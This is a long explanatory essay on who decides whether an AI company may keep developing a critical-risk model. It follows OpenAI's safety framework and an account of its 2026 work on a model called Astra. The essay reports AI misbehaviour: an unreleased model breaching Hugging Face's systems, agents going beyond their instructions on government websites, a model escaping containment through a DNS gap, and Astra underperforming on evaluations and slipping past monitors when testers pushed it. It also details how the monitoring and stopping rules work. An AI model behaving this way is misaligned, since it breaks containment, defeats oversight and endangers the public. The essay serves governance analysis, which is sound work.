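# Who decides whether an AI company may continue developing a critical-risk model

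## The decision to continue developing a dangerous model

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it measures dangerous capabilities in its AI models and what it must do when they appear. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, introduced the concept in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the purpose is to keep the risks of developing and deploying advanced models at an acceptable level. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, including security, monitoring, training and limits on access.

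Most safeguards must be ready by the time a model is released, but the highest risk thresholds apply earlier and restrict training and testing. A critical-risk model is one that has reached such a threshold. The term comes from OpenAI, which calls its higher threshold Critical; other companies use other labels. Someone must then judge whether the safeguards are good enough for work on the model to continue. OpenAI first faced this question in practice in 2026, when it classified a model called Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

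### Why a model can be dangerous before release

Checking a product just before launch makes sense when the harm comes from people using it, as with a medical device. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that advanced AI is different because a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally.

Theft is the clearest example. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model where the company can't monitor it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection after a theft. In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) expected that further training could almost certainly remove such refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost.

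A model can also take unauthorised actions during training or testing, when it often has tools and can run code. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A decision about whether to release the model would not have prevented the breach, because the model had not yet been released.

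Internal use, in which a company uses a model in its own work before or without releasing it, also poses risks. METR points to employees who might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. A model that can automate AI research could also speed up the company's progress until its oversight no longer keeps pace, even if nobody outside the company uses the model.

### OpenAI's Critical thresholds

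OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. High covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical covers capabilities that present a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to such harm, "with no ready precedent". A High model needs security controls while OpenAI develops it and full safeguards before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

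A model meets the Critical threshold:

- in biology and chemistry, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen of the most dangerous class, or can, once connected to the right equipment, engineer or make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention;
- in cybersecurity, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when someone gives it only a broad goal;
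- in AI self-improvement, if it can fully automate AI research, which would show either in an agent that outdoes human research scientists or in a generation's worth of model improvement arriving, for several months running, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

In all three areas, the prescribed response is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this allows development to resume once the company has written the standard down. Under other passages, the safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. The 2025 document contains no Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra's first results. A company in that position has to write the standard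 at about the same time as it applies it.

### Three judgements that people run together

Talk of "the safety decision" covers three separate judgements, which need different evidence and can fall to different people.

To judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders that reviews evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. SAG considers all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, and can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. It then finds that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that more evidence is needed. OpenAI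 regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, so a finding that the model has not crossed the threshold is less certain than a finding that it has. Uncertainty can also be enough for OpenAI to act. It tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, as it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

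OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges whether the safeguards suffice mainly from a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could come about, matches each to particular safeguards, gives the evidence that they work, and estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains once they are in place. SAG also considers the finding on capabilities and the marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what other companies' models already pose. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements, on stated conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models in the baseline because it feared a race to the bottom. After its review, SAG can find the safeguards sufficient, ask for more testing of them, or find them insufficient and propose changes. The standard that safeguards "sufficiently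 minimize" risk has no numerical threshold, so two careful reviewers could read the same report and disagree.

The decision on whether to continue development takes into account both of those findings, along with matters that no evaluation measures, such as the downsides of a delay and how much residual risk anyone should accept on the public's behalf. The result is an instruction to staff, which can be more specific than yes or no. A company can stop its largest training run and let small ones continue, or it can prioritize safety research. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it did both with its newest models in August 2026.

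A framework can make permission to continue depend on whether safeguards are sufficient. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test produced a warning and sufficient security measures already existed, staff had to activate them before training continued. If the measures did not exist, training had to pause unless the test was shown to be too cautious or the policy was amended. OpenAI's framework separates the assessment of safeguards from the decision to continue. Its leadership's duties include "accepting any residual risks", so the chief executive can proceed even if the advisers find the safeguards insufficient. Much of the dispute over who should decide is about who, if anyone, should be allowed to do this.

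### Development, release and the powers involved

The development decision is whether training, testing and other internal work on a model may continue, and the release decision is whether the company may make the model available to anyone outside. At release, the main worry is outside users, and the company relies heavily on refusals, identity checks and account monitoring. During development, the worries are thieves, insiders and the model's own actions, so the company relies on protecting the weights, isolating the machines and watching what the model does.

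The decisions to release a model and to continue developing it also differ in timing. A company can schedule tests around a release date, but development involves ongoing runs and experiments, and a model may cross a threshold partway through one. In 2023, Anthropic addressed this by promising to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It aimed to set the warning level about a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level, so that training could continue safely during the tests.

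Company policies have varied in whether they group internal use of a model with its release or with its further development. Anthropic's first policy grouped it with release, applying the same measures to use inside and outside the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework groups it with further development when a model is Critical, and by November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages, each with its own protections. Internal use fits better with the development decision, because a company can keep using a model internally without ever deciding whether to release it.

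Any of these judgements can involve several people with unequal powers. An advisory body makes recommendations, which the decision-maker can reject. A body with a veto can block work before it starts or resumes, even if the decision-maker wants it to go ahead. A body with the power to reverse a decision acts only after the decision is made. It must first learn of the decision, and work may continue in the meantime. That delay may be tolerable for a product recall, but it may not be for a model that could break out of its test environment next week.

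Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises but has no veto. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may overrule them. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions.

### Where the rules came from

Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023, defining a series of AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict measures, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The policy distinguished deployment risks, which arise from active use of a model and bear on when the company may release it, from containment risks, which arise from merely possessing a model and bear on when the company may train it. Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. If a model turned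 out to have already surpassed the next level, staff were to lock down the weights immediately, and the chief executive and the head of information security, among others, would consider whether to delete them.

The 2023 policy was less specific about who should judge the ordinary case. It created a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees compliance with the RSP, and required that officer to report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without equity in Anthropic that helps choose the board. But the steps for responding to a warning did not specify who determines whether the security measures are sufficient. Anthropic has since replaced much of this policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was "a comprehensive rewrite", according to the version history reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The company now publishes periodic Risk Reports,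 in which it assesses the risk from its models and explains its reasons for proceeding.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which separated development from release more sharply than its successor does. It graded risk as low, medium, high or critical, and scored each model both without safeguards and with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. So OpenAI could keep developing a model that scored critical without safeguards and high with them, but could not release it. If a model still scored critical with safeguards, OpenAI could continue only the work to make it safer. The chief executive or a delegate already made these decisions by default, and the board could overrule them.

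The 2025 revision dropped the low and medium grades and the two-score rule. OpenAI had come to see rerunning capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on as a flawed method, and preferred to assess each safeguard directly. That is probably better science, but it replaced a visible threshold with a judgement. The revision also broadened the definition of Critical in one respect and narrowed it in another. OpenAI (2023) had set the Critical threshold in cybersecurity at attacks "across all software projects", which is harder to reach than the current wording about many well-defended critical systems. It had also counted as Critical any model that could copy itself out despite the company's existing security. OpenAI has since moved self-replication to a list of research topics, which do not trigger a halt.

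On 21 May 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to a set of voluntary international commitments. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies were to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to develop or deploy a model further only if they assessed that residual risk would stay below them. If no safeguards could achieve that, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company makes this assessment itself and chooses who can order a stop. The companies also promised to develop and keep reviewing internal governance frameworks, to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

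### Four views on who should decide

One view is that the chief executive should decide, on the advice of the company's own experts. A second is that a board or trust somewhat removed from the daily business should make the final decision. A third is that an independent safety team inside the company should have the power to stop work, even if executives object. A fourth is that governments or outside reviewers should decide, because most of the people at risk are outside the company.

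## How OpenAI paused and resumed work on Astra in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems. It also slowed work on Astra, which had no part in the breach. By early September, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run, classified Astra as Critical and released it to the public.

### July: a two-week pause

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters, the groups of machines it uses for experiments, wherever the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI wrote in August that it restored a more limited and secure way of executing code "fairly quickly". Staff then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

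The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, including some of the training for Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, which can involve running code and using tools, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research environments, test them with simulated attacks, and extend its monitoring to more kinds of work.

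### August: the first Astra results

Separate evidence about Astra came from several days of evaluations and expert assessments in early August. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. The company called the assessment preliminary and had not classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

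OpenAI then paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet a new set of security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions through tools) during training, evaluation, and ordinary internal use.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Smaller runs continued so that researchers could study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment (that the model behaves as its developers intend). Some Astra training already met the new requirements and was under way. A "significant number" of other Astra jobs stayed paused until staff could move them into the hardened environments, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI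 designed the new network controls so that a single compromised job or service would not give a model unauthorised internet access.

In the same post, OpenAI said it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover these safeguards. Most of the framework dated from 2023, as Axios noted, and the models OpenAI had anticipated in it were now arriving.

### The 30-minute stopping rule and the cost of monitoring

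Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and reinforcement learning runs with its most advanced models, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The August rules required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, they required monitoring of any use with tools.

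The monitoring has several stages:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small unit of text.
2. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which use more computing power. They examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing the activity.
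4. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the work to continue. If staff cannot show that the alarm is mistaken, they can pause the work without proving that the model is doing harm or waiting for an executive. But about an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause if both intervals run in full, and in August the pause still depended on people responding to a page.

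It also depends on the monitors detecting misbehavior, and Astra, the model that prompted the new monitoring, was in one respect harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, reported that Astra had more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade oversight, it could underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found these weaknesses largely by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The first-stage detectors may help, because they measure the model's internal activity and do not rely on what it writes.

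OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model took roughly 20% as much compute as running it. The figure varied a lot between jobs, and it is a share of the compute used to run monitored models, not of OpenAI's total compute. The company did not say how much the pauses cost, although it wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Restart, classification and release

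OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It announced the restart in a public post on 1 September and said the new safety and security requirements for the run were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The large run was meant for future versions of Astra, which would probably be more capable than the model that had caused the alarm. The release decision a few days later concerned only the existing model, so evidence that it was safe to release could only partly support the restart.

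The 1 September post also announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards published on 3 September, describes the tests behind this finding. In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used, well-defended browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the public release's protections. It adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a second test, it found a way to take over a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

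Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", a sceptic could have asked for more evidence before Astra was labelled Critical. OpenAI chose to apply the label as a precaution.

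The company also declared on 1 September that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for it to be released. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. This result mainly concerns misuse by outside users, while a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach is more relevant to development. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and placed bait nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol, run without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

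On 9 September, OpenAI qualified its alignment results by adding to the system card that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings. The bait test is encouraging about one known type of failure but gives little assurance about a future version of Astra after a much larger training run.

### Whether the partial pause followed the framework

Two parts of OpenAI's 2025 framework are relevant to these events. One requires a halt to further development until the company has specified a Critical standard. In the other, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

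The rewrite OpenAI announced on 18 August did not come in time for Astra's classification two weeks later, so OpenAI used the old version. This is hard to call a breach, because "expect" expresses a forecast rather than a promise.

The halt clause is harder to judge. In OpenAI's favour, the clause applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and the company did not make that finding public until 1 September. For a model that is only forecast to reach Critical, OpenAI requires additional safeguards during development and does not mention a halt. OpenAI paused the work that lacked the new safeguards and continued the work that had them, which fits this requirement well. The new requirements for the large run were in place by the time of the formal classification, so OpenAI could argue that it had already specified what the clause demanded.

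A complete halt might also have been self-defeating, because OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out what it could do and to test which safeguards worked. The 2023 version of the framework made an exception for work to make a critical-risk model safer. OpenAI left that exception out of the 2025 halt clause, but presumably did not intend to forbid safety testing.

The case against OpenAI is that Astra was probably about as dangerous on 7 August, when the company could not clear it, as on 1 September, when the company classified it. If the clause applies only after a formal finding, a company can continue development for as long as it takes to collect the evidence. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

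OpenAI also did not limit Astra's training to safety and alignment work. It gave those jobs priority in the move to the new environments, but on 28 August it restarted its largest frontier run. An exception for safety work would not cover that run, so whether it complied depends on whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by then.

No public document settles this. The posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September describe many measures, and OpenAI wrote of "higher bars" for the large run's training environment. None of the posts identifies these measures as the Critical standard or specifies what evidence would show that a run had met it. For High models, by contrast, an appendix to the framework lists required security practices and gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them.

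The framework's separate test of whether safeguards are sufficient during development is no easier to check. OpenAI's published finding of 1 September covers release, and the system card describes the safeguards as sufficient for "Astra's public launch". The card's section on internal deployment lists encryption, access controls, universal monitoring, alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, and an initial period of restricted use. It does not include a finding that these measures are sufficient for continued training.

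On the available evidence, the partial pause is easier to defend as a sensible response than as compliance with the halt clause. OpenAI gave up time and computing power, and it tied the pauses to specific weaknesses. But the argument that it complied with the clause depends on two assumptions. The first is that the clause took effect only with the formal classification, which fits the clause's wording better than its purpose. The second is that an unpublished set of requirements counts as a Critical standard, which outsiders cannot check.

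### A second pause, and new rules in place of a new framework

OpenAI paused again in September, despite the August controls. On 25 September it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Within hours it stopped training its latest models, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, and it expected to have to pause again.

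OpenAI linked the pause to a separate event on 20 September in its incident report, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An internal research model had escaped from a restricted training environment after finding a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. TechSpot also reported that the kill switch failed.

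The government website incidents date from the summer, so they are weak evidence about the safeguards in place when the large run restarted. The escape on 20 September is more troubling because it came about three weeks after that restart and a month after OpenAI described its new network isolation. The model that escaped may have belonged to other work, so the large run itself was not necessarily unsafe. Still, the escape shows that a company can judge its containment good enough to proceed and soon afterwards discover a flaw in it.

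On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines. The company now held that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to predict.

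The guidelines strengthened the August stopping rule. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial reporter 卜, explains that a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. A newly discovered problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a security flaw, must also trigger a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still implementing these measures internally when it published the guidelines.

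By November the company had automated more of the response. Models now trained without an internet connection, and work stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research jobs, OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. This is separate from the 30 minutes that staff may spend deciding whether an alarm is false.

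OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. At the end of September, the company was "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. Until that framework appears, the public rules on developing a Critical model are the old halt clause and a series of later posts, and OpenAI has not explained which takes precedence if they conflict.

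### Who made each decision

In its three posts about the pause and the restart, OpenAI wrote that "we" could not rule out Critical capability, held back the large run and restarted it. None of the posts names the person or body that made these decisions, and none mentions the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the chief executive or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The system card is more specific about release. An internal Safeguards Report informed SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch. "Leadership" can mean the chief executive or a delegate, so the card does not identify who made the final decision. OpenAI has not disclosed whether SAG reviewed the safeguards for the restart on 28 August, what it recommended, or whether the SSC looked at the decision before or after the run began. The company's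 internal arrangements were also in dispute at the time. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which the company denied.

This silence does not break OpenAI's disclosure rules. In the framework, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning about major deployments, but not about decisions to continue training. SAG's main duties also apply to each "deployment", a word that can include large-scale internal use. A favourable review ends with a recommendation to deploy, and the framework describes no equivalent recommendation to resume training. SAG may well have made one in August, since it can make other recommendations and can review urgent risks on a fast track, but leadership was also free to resume training without one.

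The guidelines of 28 September began to fill this gap one month after the restart. As 卜 described them, a team member other than the author of a safety case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and independently assesses the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The SSC must have access to the documents.

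If these rules had applied in August, OpenAI could have named the people who allowed the large run to restart. The rules don't settle what happens if the chief executive disagrees with a veto, because the 2025 framework still gives the chief executive or a delegate "all final decisions".

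## The view that the chief executive should decide on expert advice

OpenAI's rules follow this view. The company has described in detail how it decides on releases, but has given much less detail about how it decides on developing critical-risk models.

### An approval with no named approver

OpenAI's newest formal framework is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal-compliance document from May 2026. Under it, a model whose residual risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the document does not specify who gives the approval. For more detail on OpenAI's "deployment governance", it refers readers to Appendix B of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework.

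The May framework is also stricter about release than about development. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce that risk, but it does not promise to stop training. Although OpenAI counts harm from developing or storing a model among the risks it must manage, it applies the assessment process to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so a model still in training can fall outside the process.

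The May framework sets a far lower threshold for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in the Preparedness Framework. A model still in training may have to meet only the Preparedness Framework's looser standard.

### Appendix B step by step

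OpenAI set out its decision-making process in Appendix B. For a release, it works as follows:

1. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives the reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and assesses the residual risk.
2. SAG sends leadership a recommendation with its reasons. If the group needs a final decision of its own, its chair makes it.
3. The chief executive or a delegate approves or rejects the recommendation, accepts any residual risk, and makes the go/no-go decision.
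4. The board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

Leadership also appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says it wants to keep some experience in the group while bringing in fresh perspectives. The framework does not name the members. In April 2025 a spokesperson said SAG had been working under someone named Agarwal for two months, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

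OpenAI wrote that its leadership can decide without SAG's participation, so SAG cannot delay a decision by withholding its advice.

SAG itself decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and it approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. But it only makes recommendations on changes to the framework. The chief executive decides on those changes through the same process as other decisions.

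That last rule matters for critical-risk models because the halt on development ends once OpenAI specifies a Critical standard. If OpenAI adds that standard to the framework, the chief executive approves the standard and then decides whether a particular model's safeguards meet it.

### Development falls under a general clause

The chief executive makes all final decisions, including whether to continue training. SAG must advise on deployments, but Appendix B doesn't specify what advice the chief executive must obtain before deciding to continue training.

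Another part of the framework partly fills this gap. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will choose a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training, and apply the framework to it. This could reasonably mean that SAG reviews the checkpoint as though it were a deployment, but OpenAI never says so, and SAG's instructions for judging safeguards still refer to "the proposed deployment". OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), likewise describes SAG as advising leadership on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy".

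The gap was probably an oversight, since OpenAI expected to revise the framework before it built a Critical model. The guidelines of 28 September 2026 are much more specific about training. Besides providing for the dissenting report and the vetoes, they make the senior leader in charge of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI reportedly considers this responsibility in performance reviews.

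The table shows how OpenAI's rules have changed.

| OpenAI rules | Who advises | Who decides | Is development covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | SAG | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Yes, with a limit on the risk score at which development may continue |
| April 2025 (OpenAI) | SAG, for each deployment | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Safeguards are mandatory for Critical models, but there is no separate approval step |
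| May 2026 (OpenAI) | SAG and, where appropriate, outside experts | Not stated | Yes, as something that "may be approved" |
| September 2026 guidelines (OpenAI) | The author of a dissenting report | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Yes, for frontier reinforcement learning runs |

### Other companies are usually less explicit

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. For decision-making, they looked for named risk owners (people responsible for particular risks), a management-level risk committee, and set procedures for go/no-go decisions.

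Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On governance, the part of the study that covers decision-making, the median was 20%. A company that copied the best practice in the group on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was larger for governance than for any other part of the study. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

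Most of the companies had not done so clearly. They used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and the researchers could not tell who made the final decision or who had a veto. OpenAI's Appendix B has gaps, but it names a final decision-maker.

Other companies also had few senior officials dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75% for describing an executive risk officer in detail. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

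These scores measure what companies published, and the researchers warn that actual practice may differ. A company with a low score could have good private rules. The scores also reflect some subjective judgement and predate the changes Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026.

When a framework doesn't name a decision-maker, the company's ordinary chain of command presumably applies, and that normally leads to the chief executive. So executive control may be the most common arrangement even though few companies have argued for it.

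### The case for executive authority

Perhaps the best argument for this view is that stopping work can also cause harm, and the chief executive is responsible for the consequences either way. A pause can delay safety research that needs the model, as well as tools for defending against similar models built elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that he felt great urgency both to advance the field and to prepare for such development outside the company, Axios reported. A reviewer whose only job is to prevent accidents may stop too much work, because the reviewer will be blamed if a model escapes but probably not if a pause proves unnecessary.

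The chief executive also controls money and staff. To resume work on Astra, OpenAI had to rebuild its research environments, move jobs into them, and pay for extra monitoring. A body that could only refuse permission might have stopped the training, but it could not have reassigned the engineers who made it safer. Appendix B requires the chief executive to provide the resources to carry out the framework, so the person who accepts the risk can also pay to reduce it. This is a good reason to involve the chief executive closely, but a weaker one for giving them the final decision, since a separate body could refuse permission and leave the safety work to management.

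Supporters can also argue that a single decision-maker is easier to hold accountable, because members of a committee that approves a training run can blame each other if it ends badly. The public can hold a single decision-maker accountable only if the company says who decided. Appendix B allows the chief executive to delegate the decision, and OpenAI has not named the person who approved the August restart, so one person had the power to decide without being publicly accountable for it.

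The chief executive's access to information only partly supports this view. A chief executive can combine test results with knowledge of the company's security, finances and confidential talks with governments, and no adviser is likely to see all of that. But on technical questions, such as whether a test environment can contain a model, the chief executive relies on other people's summaries, much as a board member would.

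The need for speed is a better reason to let many people stop work than to let one person restart it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to act across its research clusters at once. Teams that receive a serious alert can now pause the activity themselves, so stopping depends much less on senior leaders than it did then. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind the 35-second stop. If that system fails, the model's output is also halted. Restarting is rarely so urgent. OpenAI's largest run was on hold for at least ten days in August, which left time for a committee to meet.

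### A decision-maker with an interest in continuing

The main objection is that the chief executive has more to gain from continuing than almost anyone else, and also judges whether continuing is safe. A better model can bring revenue, investment and prestige, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company. Evidence about safeguards is often ambiguous, and even an honest chief executive with a strong reason to continue may read it too favourably.

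*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, compares this arrangement to the one under which the space shuttle Challenger was launched and lost in 1986. Engineers could advise against the launch but could not veto it, and the people who decided were under political pressure. The commentary proposes that the team running the tests, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), leadership and the board should each be able to block a risky step.

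The Challenger case also supports a smaller change than a veto, a rule that experts' objections must reach whoever makes the final decision. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know the engineers had initially advised against it. Either a veto or such a rule might have prevented the launch. Appendix B has no such rule for disagreements within SAG. The chair settles them, and OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning but does not mention minority opinions. The dissenting reports OpenAI introduced in September 2026 are an improvement, even if the chief executive keeps the final decision.

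A defender of executive authority could reply that OpenAI paused more than once, and that it slowed Astra before that model had caused any public incident. This is decent evidence against the claim that a company with a commercial interest will never pause, but weaker evidence for giving the power to the chief executive, because OpenAI hasn't said who ordered the pauses. The temptation to put commercial interests first is also likely to be greatest when a company is deciding whether to restart.

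A different objection applies even if the chief executive judges the evidence perfectly and without bias. As the 2023 commentary points out, OpenAI's structure treats decisions to proceed and to halt the same way, so the chief executive can reject advice to stop as easily as advice to continue. Yet OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for harms that are felt immediately or can't be remedied. If continuing by mistake could cause such harm, while pausing by mistake usually wastes time and money, continuing should require more agreement than stopping. But a pause could also do permanent damage if a less careful rival pulled ahead. How much this risk should count depends on how close the rivals are and whether they would slow down too.

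### Advisers who depend on the person they advise

The chief executive's power over SAG makes the conflict of interest worse. A member who recommends a halt knows that leadership will decide within a year whether to reappoint them. Because OpenAI didn't name SAG's members in the framework, outsiders may not notice if one leaves after a disagreement.

Much of this has an innocent explanation, since executives normally choose their own advisers, and advisers who can't work with the chief executive may have little influence. SAG can seek opinions from independent experts, and OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who rejected a clear warning would therefore have some difficulty hiding it from staff. But SAG's approval gives the public less assurance than approval from people the chief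 executive can't replace.

OpenAI could reduce this problem and still leave the final decision to the chief executive. It could appoint SAG members for longer fixed terms, publish their names, and require the chief executive to give written reasons for rejecting their advice. It could also narrow the rule against filibustering, which currently allows leadership to skip the group entirely. A deadline for SAG's advice would prevent the group from blocking work through delay, and OpenAI already has a fast-track procedure for urgent risks.

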